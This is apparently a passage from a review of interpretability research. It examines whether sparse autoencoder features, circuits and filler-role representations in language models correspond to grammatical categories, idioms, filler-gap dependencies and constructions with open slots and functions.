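For each phenomenon and layer, GPT-4o examined the ten features with the best scores and picked out those that seemed to match. Their average scores were:

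| Level of language | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Word structure | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Use in context | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Picking the best of a very large number of features on only 50 pairs inflates scores like these. A separate check of three features is more convincing. The feature for intransitive verbs fired on 74 of 80 sentences with such a verb, and on none of the sentences with transitive, ditransitive, linking or modal verbs. But three linguists reviewed 290 candidate features and accepted only 121, so a good score does not guarantee that linguists will accept a feature. GPT-4o agreed with the linguists on 279 of the 290.

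Some of the pairs also don't make clear what a feature has matched. One pair, meant to test for information that speaker and listener share, consists of "Have you seen the blue notebook anywhere?" and the same question without "the". A feature for the word "the" would pass that test. Jing and colleagues illustrate removing a passive by replacing "is eaten" with "eats", which also changes who does the eating.

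Most of the units in this search are traditional grammatical categories, such as past tense, plural and intransitive verb. The list also includes patterns that any constructionist would recognise, such as clefts, resultatives, tag questions and the Chinese causative. But the published scores are averages for whole levels of language, so they don't include a separate score for the resultative. The pairs also don't contrast a construction with others that look like it, and GPT-4o and o1 made mistakes on that kind of contrast with resultatives and depictives.

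### Where the features are and what they do

Jing and colleagues also ran 50 varied English sentences through the model and recorded which of the matched features were most active in each layer. They divide the layers into four stages:

| Layers | Typical phenomena |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | past tense, plural, word endings, passive voice |
| 3–8 | relative clauses, clefts, inversion, ellipsis |
| 9–16 | questions, tag questions, discourse markers, politeness |
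| 17–31 | metaphor, personification, imperatives, politeness |

The boundaries between the stages are loose, since politeness and euphemism appear in both of the last two and metaphor appears in the second and fourth. But if the general order is right, it is harder to argue that one feature represents a whole construction. One feature in layer 5 might detect the word order of a question, while a different feature in layer 12 represents that someone is asking something.

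To test whether the features affect the output, Jing and colleagues set a feature's strength to 10 or to 0 and had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the text. They did the same with randomly chosen features from the same layer. They published results for five phenomena:

| Phenomenon | More prominent at 10 (random features) | Less prominent at 0 (random features) |
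|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) |
| Linking verb | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) |
| Causality | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) |
| Simile | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) |
| Politeness | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) |

Strengthening the feature worked better than strengthening a random one in every case, but ablating it had a clear effect only for politeness. A strength of 10 is several times what these features normally reach, and in the past-tense case it made the text barely coherent.

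Jing and colleagues suggest that ablation fails because several features carry the same phenomenon and compensate for the loss of one. They tested this by changing up to four simile or politeness features in layer 26 at once, but the advantage over random features hardly grew. The features that compensate may be in other layers. Some of the matched features may also merely accompany a phenomenon that the model handles elsewhere. Simile, whose features did worst under ablation, is the closest of the five phenomena to a construction, since English has a few patterns for it such as "as [adjective] as a [noun]".

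### Grammatical features in many languages

Grammatical categories look more robust in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, by Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025). The researchers used sentences in 23 languages and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. For each language and category, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on the model's middle layer. They then estimated which SAE features most affected the probe's output and kept the top 32.

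Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature shared by at least two languages, the Llama probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

These results concern only the probes' answers, so Brinkmann and colleagues also adjusted the features while the model was translating. They could change the grammar of the translation in a targeted way.

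The units here are traditional grammatical categories rather than constructions. A construction such as the ditransitive has a form that belongs to a particular language, whereas "plural" applies to both Turkish and German nouns. Features and categories don't match one to one, however. The features for masculine gender and those for singular number overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of categories. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages express the two in a single form, such as French "il". Constructionists would expect this overlap, since they start from forms and their meanings, and "il" carries both meanings.

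Jing and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. For 24 phenomena shared by English and Chinese, the features overlapped more in meaning and use than in word structure and syntax. But Brinkmann and colleagues compared only languages that mark the category in question, whereas Chinese has no grammatical gender and does not mark tense with verb endings. Languages may well share features where they draw the same distinction and have different ones where they build sentences differently.

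### How plural subjects get plural verbs

Subject-verb agreement involves at least two words, so it shows how a model handles a grammatical pattern that spans more than one token. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* traces agreement through Pythia-70M step by step.

After "the dogs that the woman sees", the next verb has to agree with "dogs", not "woman". Several features on the word "dogs" mark a plural noun. Attention then carries this information to "sees", the last token so far, where other features raise the probability of plural verbs such as "are" and "have". Setting one of the plural-noun features to its value for "dog" moved one of the plural-verb features 75% of the way to its singular level.

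The route depends on the sentence. When the noun comes directly before the verb, the model doesn't need attention. In longer sentences it uses two routes at once, one straight from the noun to the last token and one through the word after the noun. The second route spreads the plural signal over the whole relative clause, which causes errors. In "the lawyers that the minister …", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the signal from "lawyers" makes a plural verb more likely. Removing one feature from the last token corrected much of this error.

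Pythia-70M mostly marks plurals, with the singular as the default. In three of the four sets of test sentences, the study found features that promote the plural on nouns but none that promote the singular. Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B were much the same. A grammar book would list singular and plural side by side, so someone who labelled features from the book would look for singular features and find few.

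"Plural noun" is also too broad a label for most of these features. In Pythia-70M, one responds mainly to people and organisations ("workers", "firms"), another to objects ("lamps", "screws"), and a third to a mixture of art, learning and religion ("songs", "saints"). Other features behave almost identically to one another, which may be an accident of how the SAE split them. Each of the larger models has one dominant number feature and a few minor ones.

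The study shows that steering alone can lead researchers to mislabel a feature. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers added it to the end of "the man that the dog sees". In normal operation, however, that feature tracks the number of the nearer noun, "dog", so the model doesn't use it for this kind of agreement.

Each feature in the chain corresponds to a traditional category, either plural noun or plural verb. The pattern in which a plural subject takes a plural verb exists only in the sequence of steps, not in a feature of its own.

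### The search for ungrammaticality features

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, asked whether models have features that fire when a sentence breaks a grammatical rule. They used minimal pairs for 13 phenomena and six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They selected the features that fired more on the ungrammatical sentences and ablated them. A true detector of violations had to pass three tests at once:

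- ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more probable;
- it leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged;
- it affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Features passed the first test for most phenomena, but they passed all three with statistical significance for only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2 small. No single feature worked for every phenomenon. Ablating the candidate features for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, so these features seem to affect the probability of any sentence, grammatical or not.

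The third test is strict because, as Hardy and Padó define it, the model must also rate the ungrammatical sentences as more probable than the grammatical ones after the ablation. Agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books") failed it, although ablation raised the ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and the grammatical ones by only 0.05. Some features may therefore be partly selective.

Ungrammaticality is a judgment about a sentence, and neither construction grammar nor traditional grammar has a unit for it. A constructionist would say that "explain them the problem" sounds wrong because speakers have a well-established alternative, so a general detector would have nothing to detect. The negative result fits that account, but it also fits almost any theory in which a grammar lists what is possible.

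### One mechanism for seven constructions

In "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", "the gazelle" is the object of "ate" but comes well before it. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty place after "ate" a gap. (This is a different sense of "filler" from the word that occupies a slot.) Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions also have gaps. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether a model handles seven of these constructions in the same way.

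They worked with pairs such as "I know who the man liked", where the sentence can end, and "I know that the man liked", which still needs an object. The intervention takes a little of the first sentence's activation and puts it into the second:

new activation = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here s is the activation from the sentence with a gap, b is the activation from the sentence without one, and a is a direction of length one. The formula replaces the part of b that lies along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Training adjusts only a, until the altered model predicts that the second sentence will end after "liked".

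Boguraev and colleagues then applied a direction learned from some constructions to a different one. For example, a direction learned from questions and relative clauses might make the model predict a gap in a cleft. Such transfers worked well in Pythia-1.4B, much better than transfers to two control tasks that involve no gap. Two larger Pythia models gave similar results.

The transfer was uneven, however. It was weaker when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), even when both used the same construction. The mechanism tended to transfer from frequent constructions to rare ones. Relative clauses were an exception. They were the most frequent of the seven constructions but transferred little to the others, probably because they differ from them in several ways. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also worked poorly around the first verb of two-clause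 sentences. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these patterns, summarizes the findings as one shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

Part of this result fits what generative linguists expect, which is general-purpose components that belong to no single construction. But a fully general rule would work the same way for "who" and "what", and for common and rare constructions. Constructionists expect both the word and the construction's frequency to matter, and the evidence fits a network in which specific constructions share a more general one.

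The direction *a* resembles a feature because it is a single direction with a describable effect. But the researchers trained it on labelled pairs, with a separate direction for every layer and word position. An SAE dictionary might not contain any of these directions. If it does, "filler-gap dependency" would be a better label than the name of any of the seven constructions.

### What happens inside an idiom

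Fixed idioms are the most likely constructions to have their own features, because they vary so little. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced eight of them through Gemma-2-2B. It first compared activations on the last word of "That was a piece of cake", "That was easy" and "That was a slice of cake". By layer 4, the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with "easy", while altered versions of the idiom stayed below about 0.45. The model had evidently represented the idiom's figurative meaning by then.

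To find out how, Gomes replaced connections inside the model, one at a time, with those from the altered sentence, and kept the ones whose replacement noticeably changed the similarity. The remaining connections and the parts they join form a circuit that accounts for most of the similarity. In the first three layers, attention brings information from words such as "piece" to the last word of the idiom. In the next few layers, the model turns this combination into the figurative meaning. Almost nothing happens at the words in between, perhaps because "a piece of" can continue in so many ways.

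The same few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, helped process several idioms, and one head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight. The heads respond to a match between particular words, which differs for each idiom, rather than to a general property of being an idiom. A head links two words when the product of their signals is high. In the layer 2 head, the product was 72 for "bucket" and "kicked", but only 10 for "bucket" and "missed".

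A label such as "idioms" would therefore fit the head better than it would fit any feature. But the idiom's meaning forms on one token within a few layers, so an SAE trained on layer 4 or 5 could well have a feature that fires on "cake" only when it completes the idiom. Gomes didn't train one, and eight idioms in one model are a small sample. Gerasimov and colleagues found stable features for "no longer" and "so as to" in GPT-2, which makes similar features plausible for other fixed phrases.

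### One token at a time

A construction usually covers several tokens, but a standard SAE encodes the activation at one token. In a left-to-right model, that activation contains information about earlier tokens, because attention has brought it there, but none about later ones.

This limits where a feature for a construction can fire. In "the longer this goes on, the worse it gets", the first three words could still belong to "the longer this route is". The comparative correlative is reasonably certain only at "worse", so a feature for the whole pattern would fire there at the earliest. Someone looking at highlighted examples would see a list of comparatives and might label the feature "things getting worse". The earlier words would activate other features, and the dictionary would not show that these features belong to the same construction.

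Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace this problem to the way researchers train SAEs. The loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the tokens of a text would leave it unchanged. In statistical terms, training assumes that the features at one position are independent of those at every other:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

where z₁ is the list of feature strengths at the first token and z_T the list at the last. Real activations are nothing like this. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding tokens can account for up to about 80% of the variation in a token's activation. They also found that activations grow more complex as a text goes on, while an SAE has the same budget of active features at every position. If the budget is too small, the SAE can represent two very similar activations with different sets of features.

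### Longer spans

One remedy is to encode a stretch of text instead of a token. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on averaged passages, which had twice the usual share of high-level features and performed better on practical tests. One test was to recognise passages in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another, with giveaway words such as "wait" removed. A feature from the averaged SAE recognised 66% of these passages, while features from two token-level SAEs recognised under 5%.

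Another version encodes one passage to predict the average activation of its neighbour. This rewards encoding what the two passages share, which is more often their subject than their wording. Given a passage, this version ranked the neighbour among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE, even though the two passages shared few words.

These clear gains are for concepts. People can express a concept such as changing one's plan in many forms, while a construction has a particular form. The shortest passages Wang and colleagues trained on were 32 tokens long, which is longer than most constructions, so the average mixes a construction with the text around it. Passages of five or ten tokens would suit constructions better. The count of high-level features also excluded any feature that a fixed phrase could explain, which would rule out a feature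 for "let alone".

Lubana and colleagues keep the token as the unit and add a memory of what came before. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + new part

An attention layer works out the predictable part from the earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder handles the rest. On a set of simple stories, the method explained 73% of the variance, about the same as the best standard SAE (72%). In 50 other stories with clearly separate events, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event. Standard SAEs showed little of this structure and mainly grouped tokens by word.

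The test closest to grammar used garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues grouped the words in each sentence by how similar their codes were. The groups from the predictable part fit the correct reading, while those from the standard SAE fit the misleading one ("the old man"). The researchers then compared 50 garden-path sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between subject and verb stayed nearly constant in the predictable part but varied widely in the standard SAEs.

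The second result is weaker than it looks because the predictable part is designed to change slowly, so neighbouring words will have similar codes whether or not the model represents the sentence's meaning. The method also makes labelling harder. Its sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, so the part that carries information across several words doesn't come as a short list of features someone could name.

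### Feature, set of features or circuit?

How many features best match a construction depends on how much of the construction is fixed. For an idiom or a set phrase, a single feature on the last token is a reasonable candidate, because the model has processed the whole phrase by that point. A category such as plural corresponds to a small set of features in Pythia-70M, each for a different kind of noun, and to something closer to a single feature in larger models.

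A circuit is a better match than a single feature for constructions with open slots, which make the strongest case for construction grammar. A relation between positions defines such a construction. In the two cases researchers have followed closely, agreement and filler-gap dependencies, the model handled that relation through steps on several tokens. This conclusion is an extrapolation, because neither case is a typical construction and nobody has traced the ditransitive or "let alone" in this way.

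A construction label can still be useful for a feature inside such a circuit if it specifies the feature's part in the pattern. "Fires on the second comparative of 'the X-er …, the Y-er …'" is a testable prediction, whereas "comparative correlative" doesn't specify which words should activate the feature.

Labelling whole circuits would take far more work. The number study needed hundreds of verb pairs and several sets of matched sentences to describe one category in a six-layer model, and its circuit for the longest sentences was too complex to draw. Its method also works only for behaviour that shows up in a single next token. The researchers say they don't yet know how to extend it to verbs the model writes as two tokens, such as "upholds", let alone to a construction that takes a whole clause to complete.

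## Whether a feature can have an open slot and a function side

A list of words is enough to describe many features. A construction also has slots that different words can fill and a meaning or use for the whole pattern, which a word list lacks. It isn't obvious that a feature can have either, because a feature is only a direction with one number at each token. That number can't show both that a pattern is present and which of thousands of words fills a slot.

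### Who sees whom

The difficulty is clearest when one activation has to represent a whole sentence, as the activation at the final full stop often does. Suppose this activation is the sum of one direction for each word. "The actor sees the chef" gives actor + sees + chef, and "the chef sees the actor" gives chef + sees + actor. Order makes no difference to a sum, so the two activations are identical and contain no information about who sees whom.

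A dictionary can avoid this by giving every pairing of word and position its own feature, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". These features distinguish the two sentences, but none of them has an open slot, because each specifies both the slot and its filler. Covering 50,000 words in 20 positions would also take a million features, and nothing in the dictionary would connect "actor as subject" with "chef as subject" or "actor as object".

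A feature for "[X]'s" could fire after any word, but it would be open only in the sense that its firing doesn't depend on the filler. If it fires equally strongly for "Anna's" and "Peter's", the model has to store the name somewhere else. A slot in a construction needs both a pattern that accepts many fillers and a record of which one is there.

### Binding fillers to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a solution by 1990, called the tensor product representation. Each word has a list of numbers f, the filler, and each position has a list of numbers r, the role. The representation multiplies each filler by its role before adding:

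h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which for two lists is a grid that contains every number in one list times every number in the other. In an invented example that leaves out the verb, the fillers are actor = (2, 1) and chef = (1, 3), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). Each cell below gives the two rows of a grid:

| Sentence | Subject ⊗ | Object ⊗ | Sum |
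|---|---|---|---|
| "The actor sees the chef" | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (3, 1), (4, 3) |
| "The chef sees the actor" | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (4, 1) |

Adding the fillers alone would give (3, 4) for both sentences, but the two grids differ.

To recover the subject, one needs a list u whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here u = (1, −1) works. Taking the dot product of u with each row of the first grid gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is (2, 1), the actor. The same u applied to the second grid gives 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3, the chef. For the object, u = (0, 1) picks out the other word in each case. In general, this step, called unbinding, gives

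h uⱼ = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

because every term except the one for role j is multiplied by zero. It works perfectly as long as no role is a combination of the others.

The slot in this scheme is fully open because a single u recovers the subject whatever the word is, even if that word has never been a subject before.

### Tests on simple sentences

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests whether real models represent sentences in this way. The researchers generated all 29,645 possible sentences of the form "the [noun] will [verb] the [noun]", using 77 occupations as nouns and five verbs. They took one activation per sentence, either from an embedding model or from a language model's last layer at the full stop. Then they trained fillers, roles and a matrix that converts the grid to the size of the activation, so that the result matched the real activation as closely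 as possible.

They also used the trained fillers and roles to build SAEs without the usual SAE training. Each SAE has 159 features: 77 for nouns as subjects, 77 for nouns as objects and five for verbs. They computed the strength of the feature "actor as subject" by unbinding the subject and measuring how well the result matched "actor".

| Model | Type | Fit of the filler-role formula | Feature quality, built SAE | Feature quality, ordinary SAE |
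|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 | 99.8% | 72.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 | 99.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 | 99.9% | 97.9% |

The fit is the share of the variation between new sentences that the formula explains. Feature quality is how often a feature activates more strongly on a sentence that has its word in its position than on one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. The ordinary SAEs were trained without labels, so the researchers assigned each feature to the word and position it matched best.

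The built SAEs explained 96% of the variation in the activations on average. For the language models, this is much more than the formula explains. A feature in an SAE can take any strength, whereas the formula only allows a word to be present or absent in a position. Good reconstruction is therefore weaker support for the theory than it seems.

Another experiment used activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the model should answer "actor". Copying the right activation from the same prompt about a linguist changes the answer to "linguist". The researchers repeated this in three language models, using a calculated difference between the two subjects instead of a copied activation, so they didn't need to run the model on both prompts. The effects of the calculated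 and ordinary patches had a correlation above 0.999 across all layers and positions.

### Do the two positions share a word?

These results show that a word in a given position makes much the same contribution to the activation whatever the other words are. They don't yet show that "actor" is the same filler in both positions. Each filler had at least 128 numbers and there were only 82 words, so the formula can assign a separate direction to every pairing of word and position, as a flat list would. A flat list could fit the sentences just as well, and it would give the same difference between "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject" to use in patching.

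An experiment in an appendix separates the two accounts. The researchers held out every sentence with any of seven nouns as subject or seven others as object, trained the formula on the rest, and tested it on the held-out sentences. A flat list would have no entry for "professor as subject" if "professor" had appeared only as an object. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the held-out sentences, compared with 97% for sentences with familiar pairings. Most of the words in the test sentences were in familiar positions, which must have helped. But if the subject accounts for anything like a third of the variation, getting the unfamiliar nouns wrong would have lowered the score much more.

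This is good evidence for shared fillers in the three embedding models. The researchers didn't run the test on the language models, and the formula also fits those models less well. They suggest this is because nothing trains the activation at a full stop to summarise the sentence.

### One template for every sentence

The researchers supplied both the template and its roles. Every sentence follows that template, so the experiment can't show how a model represents which pattern a sentence follows. The subject is also always the second word, so the results can't distinguish a role for subjects from a role for second words. A sentence such as "tomorrow the actor will see the chef", where the subject is the third word, would separate the two.

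The slots are also less selective than those of most constructions. The researchers chose verbs for which any of the 77 occupations makes sense as subject or object. A constructionist would want to know about patterns like "X is the new Y", where the filler of one slot limits the filler of the other. A plain sum of filler-role pairs has no term for such a limit, although the model could apply the limit elsewhere.

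Even if the theory is right for ordinary text, the open slot belongs to the activation as a whole. The features extracted from the activation are filled slots, such as "actor as subject", and the open slot is the arrangement that 77 of them share. Someone who labels features one at a time would write 77 labels, each containing a noun, and might never notice the slot.

### The two sides of a feature

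An SAE gives every feature two sides by design. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the activation. Even a randomly generated feature would therefore pair a firing condition with an effect, so the interesting question is how the two sides are related.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly reflect what is in the text, from output features, which mainly change what the model writes next. They start with the logit lens, a shortcut that applies the model's final output step directly to a feature's decoder direction. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and they keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

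A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model then ranks highest:

output score = (1 − r/V) p after steering − (1 − r/V) p before steering

Here p is that token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. The score is near 1 if steering makes one of the 20 tokens almost certain, and near 0 if it makes no difference.

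A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it a great deal, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a moderate strength, it turned a sentence about a woman in the distance into one about a girl with messy hair.

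In samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. Few features scored highly on both. The input score measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes, not how clear its form side is, so this result doesn't show that few features pair a form with a function. A feature that fired on "let" and promoted "alone" would have an input score near zero, even if we could describe precisely what activates it. So would feature 556 from the dictionary of Cunningham and colleagues, which fires on apostrophes and promotes "s".

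Among the exceptions that score well on both, one fires on "contact", and strengthening it makes the model write "lenses". Others fire on "long" and promote "term", on "mission" and promote "statement", or on "enter" and promote "into". Each promotes a word that often follows the one it fires on. Labeling the first feature "contact" would leave out the effect of strengthening it, though most people would choose that label because the feature's top tokens are that word in several languages.

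Choosing features by their output score also improves steering, though by less than the "2–3x" that Arad and colleagues claim. On a standard benchmark with features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, SAEs scored 0.19 in an earlier study. Arad and colleagues got 0.29 without selection and 0.55 after dropping features with low output scores. In layer 31, their results rose only from 0.39 to 0.47. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

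### Labels written from the output

If a feature's effect differs from what activates it, its label should describe both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual labels, written from activating passages, with two kinds written from the output. One uses the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the feature. The other uses the tokens whose scores change most when someone strengthens the feature on 32 random passages.

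To test how well a label describes a feature's effect on the output, they strengthened the feature and two random ones, and asked a language model which of the three sets of resulting texts fitted the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 features, labels from activating passages succeeded 49% of the time, labels from the logit lens 57%, and labels from changed scores 55%. Labels from activating passages were better at describing what activates a feature, and labels that combined the sources generally did better on both tests.

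One of their examples is close to an entry in a constructicon. The feature fires on text about competition in business and society, and it promotes the idea of war. Neither half explains the feature alone, but together they suggest "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". A constructionist would write [N war], meaning a fierce contest over N that involves no fighting. The two halves don't establish this meaning, since a feature that promoted the idea of real wars in articles about trade would have the same two labels. Still, the template predicts that the feature should be strong just before "war" in such phrases, which neither half predicts alone.

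To find out how often this happens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both labels for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests:

| Relation between the labels | Share | What it suggests for naming |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | one word or concept covers both sides |
| The output label is more general | 23% | a concept, with a note on when it applies |
| Each describes a different part of a whole | 23% | a pattern might cover both |
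| No clear relation | 13% | two separate descriptions |

The last column is an interpretation, not part of the study. Going by the table, construction labels could help with roughly a quarter of the features that have two accurate labels, though a pattern wouldn't necessarily fit all of these. In the study's example, one label mentions political events and the other mentions days, weeks and months.

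Similar input and output labels may also be common for a reason unrelated to meaning. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a direction that resembles a word's vector on the input side also resembles it on the output side.

Labels based on a feature's output are limited too, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. They can only describe effects that tokens express, so they work badly for features that track position. Putting part of a sentence in the background, which constructionists count as a function, would probably be just as hard to describe with a list of promoted tokens.

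### Effects inside the model

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate both sides of a feature from the weights, without texts or labelling models. They compare the encoder weights with the vectors that represent tokens entering the model to find which tokens the feature responds to. They compare the decoder direction with the output matrix to find which tokens it promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and the scores are concentrated on a few of them.

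About a quarter of Gemma-2 features passed on the output side. This share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses different matrices for reading and writing, features that recognise coherent sets of tokens are common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third. Those that promote coherent sets are almost absent at first but make up more than half of the features in the last layer. In Gemma, both kinds are common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle.

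Features in the middle layers do affect attention, however. Liu and Deng also calculated how each decoder direction affects attention in the next layer. Some features make a token draw its information from a very small set of other features. Others make a token a source of information for many later tokens. Removing features of the first kind changed attention in the predicted place a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparison features did. For the second kind, the median was 9 to 37 times.

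A feature like this can have an important role without an associated word on either side. That should interest constructionists, because a pattern with open slots depends on relations between positions, and a model relates positions through attention. But Liu and Deng didn't connect any of these features with a grammatical pattern. Such a feature might link the two comparatives in "the longer this goes on, the worse it gets", or it might link an opening bracket and its closing bracket.

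### Values and pointers

So far, we have assumed that a feature does the same thing each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) test this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They borrow two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer stores the location of one. A value-like feature stands for fixed information, such as a fact about Paris, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies.

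They used five tasks with Gemma-2-2B:

| Task | Example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | a run of random words appears twice, and the model gives the word that followed it the first time | the prompt |
| Word content | the prompt links "produce" and "smell" with "find", then lists both among other words | the prompt |
| Invented rules | every "storpist" is a "stopin", so a new storpist is too | the prompt |
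| Translation | after several examples, "apple" in German | the prompt and training |
| City and country | the country that Paris is in | training |

For the first four tasks, they picked features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of the examples. Each combination of task and SAE had between 4 and 78 such features, and some appeared in several tasks. Removing nine of them from one SAE cut the model's accuracy on the word-content task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average.

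For the last task, they searched for the smallest set of features that would carry a city's country from one prompt to another. Swapping in the features for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing, for example, the language it associates with Paris. This set shared no features with the sets for the other tasks. In one dictionary of about 65,000 features, it still contained 12,900, so it probably includes many that have little to do with countries.

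They then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded

effect = token scores without the feature − token scores with it

Both runs use the SAE's rebuilt activation, so the SAE's errors don't count toward the effect. Each effect is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. If a feature always does the same thing, all its effects point in one direction, and the average cosine similarity between them is close to 1. If it does a few related things, the effects vary along a few directions. Otherwise they are diffuse or fit no description.

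| SAE type | Value-like features tested | Effects along a few directions | Effects in one direction | Pointer-like features tested | Effects along a few directions | Effects in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 1,078 (14%) | 5 | 135 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-k | 1,167 | 424 (36%) | 14 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 530 (30%) | 6 | 54 | 1 | 2 |

A Matryoshka SAE learns general and specific features together. The table counts a pointer-like feature once for each task in which it appears.

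Almost no feature of either kind has a single, constant effect, so a label like "promotes X" is too simple for most of the features in this study, which covers only one layer of one model. Value-like features have structured effects much more often than pointer-like ones, but most value-like features don't have them either. Of the 239 pointer-like cases, 159 fitted none of the descriptions and 74, about a third, were diffuse or unresolved.

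Hoang and colleagues attribute the diffuse effects of these features to copying. Copying "apple" has to raise the score of "apple", and copying "car" has to raise the score of "car", so the same operation has a different effect for each word it copies.

This explanation is plausible, but the method for selecting features made the result likely in advance. The study looked for features that were active before almost every answer, and those answers varied enormously. A feature tied to France, by contrast, is mostly active where the relevant answers are similar. A fairer comparison would hold the copied word fixed and change everything else in the prompt. If a feature supports copying, its effects should point in one direction across prompts where the copied word is "apple" and in another where it is "car". The study did check whether effects fell into a few groups, but each group had to contain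 at least a tenth of the contexts, so it could not have found a separate group for each of dozens of words.

### A slot or a variable?

Pointer-like features partly resemble open slots. In the example with the actor and the chef, the same u gave a different word depending on the sentence. A pointer-like feature also stays active while the word changes, and its effect seems to change with the word. This makes it much more like an open slot than a feature that ignores its filler.

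A pointer-like feature is less like a slot in other respects. It doesn't contain the filler, which has to come from elsewhere in the activation or from an earlier token. It also isn't tied to a particular pattern, whereas a slot belongs to its construction and accepts only suitable fillers. In one SAE, the features for copying and for word content overlapped by 40%, although the two tasks have quite different forms.

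The features in the copying task accepted any random word, so they look more like the unrestricted variables that Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg associate with rules than like slots in a construction. This may only be because the tasks included no unsuitable fillers. One could look for features that stay active across many instances of "X is the new Y" and test whether they weaken when Y is a poor match for X. Embedding models seem to reuse the same fillers in different positions, and some SAE features seem to support operations on changing content, but nobody has yet shown that a feature represents a slot with the restrictions of a particular construction.

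### An effect is not a meaning

A deeper problem with the function side is that the studies above measure effects on next-token scores or on attention, while linguists use "function" to mean what a speaker conveys by using a construction, or what a hearer can infer from it. The sentence "I doubt you could get Fred to eat squid, let alone Louise" conveys that Louise would be harder to persuade than Fred. A feature that fires on "let" and raises the score of "alone" has a clear effect, but it need not represent that comparison.

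In small models such as Pythia-70M, a feature's effect on the output can differ from the meaning of the construction it represents. Pythia-70M has learned the form of "let alone" but not its meaning. If its dictionary contains a feature for the phrase, a label based on the feature's effect on the output could be entirely accurate, but the linguists' definition of the phrase would still be wrong for that feature.

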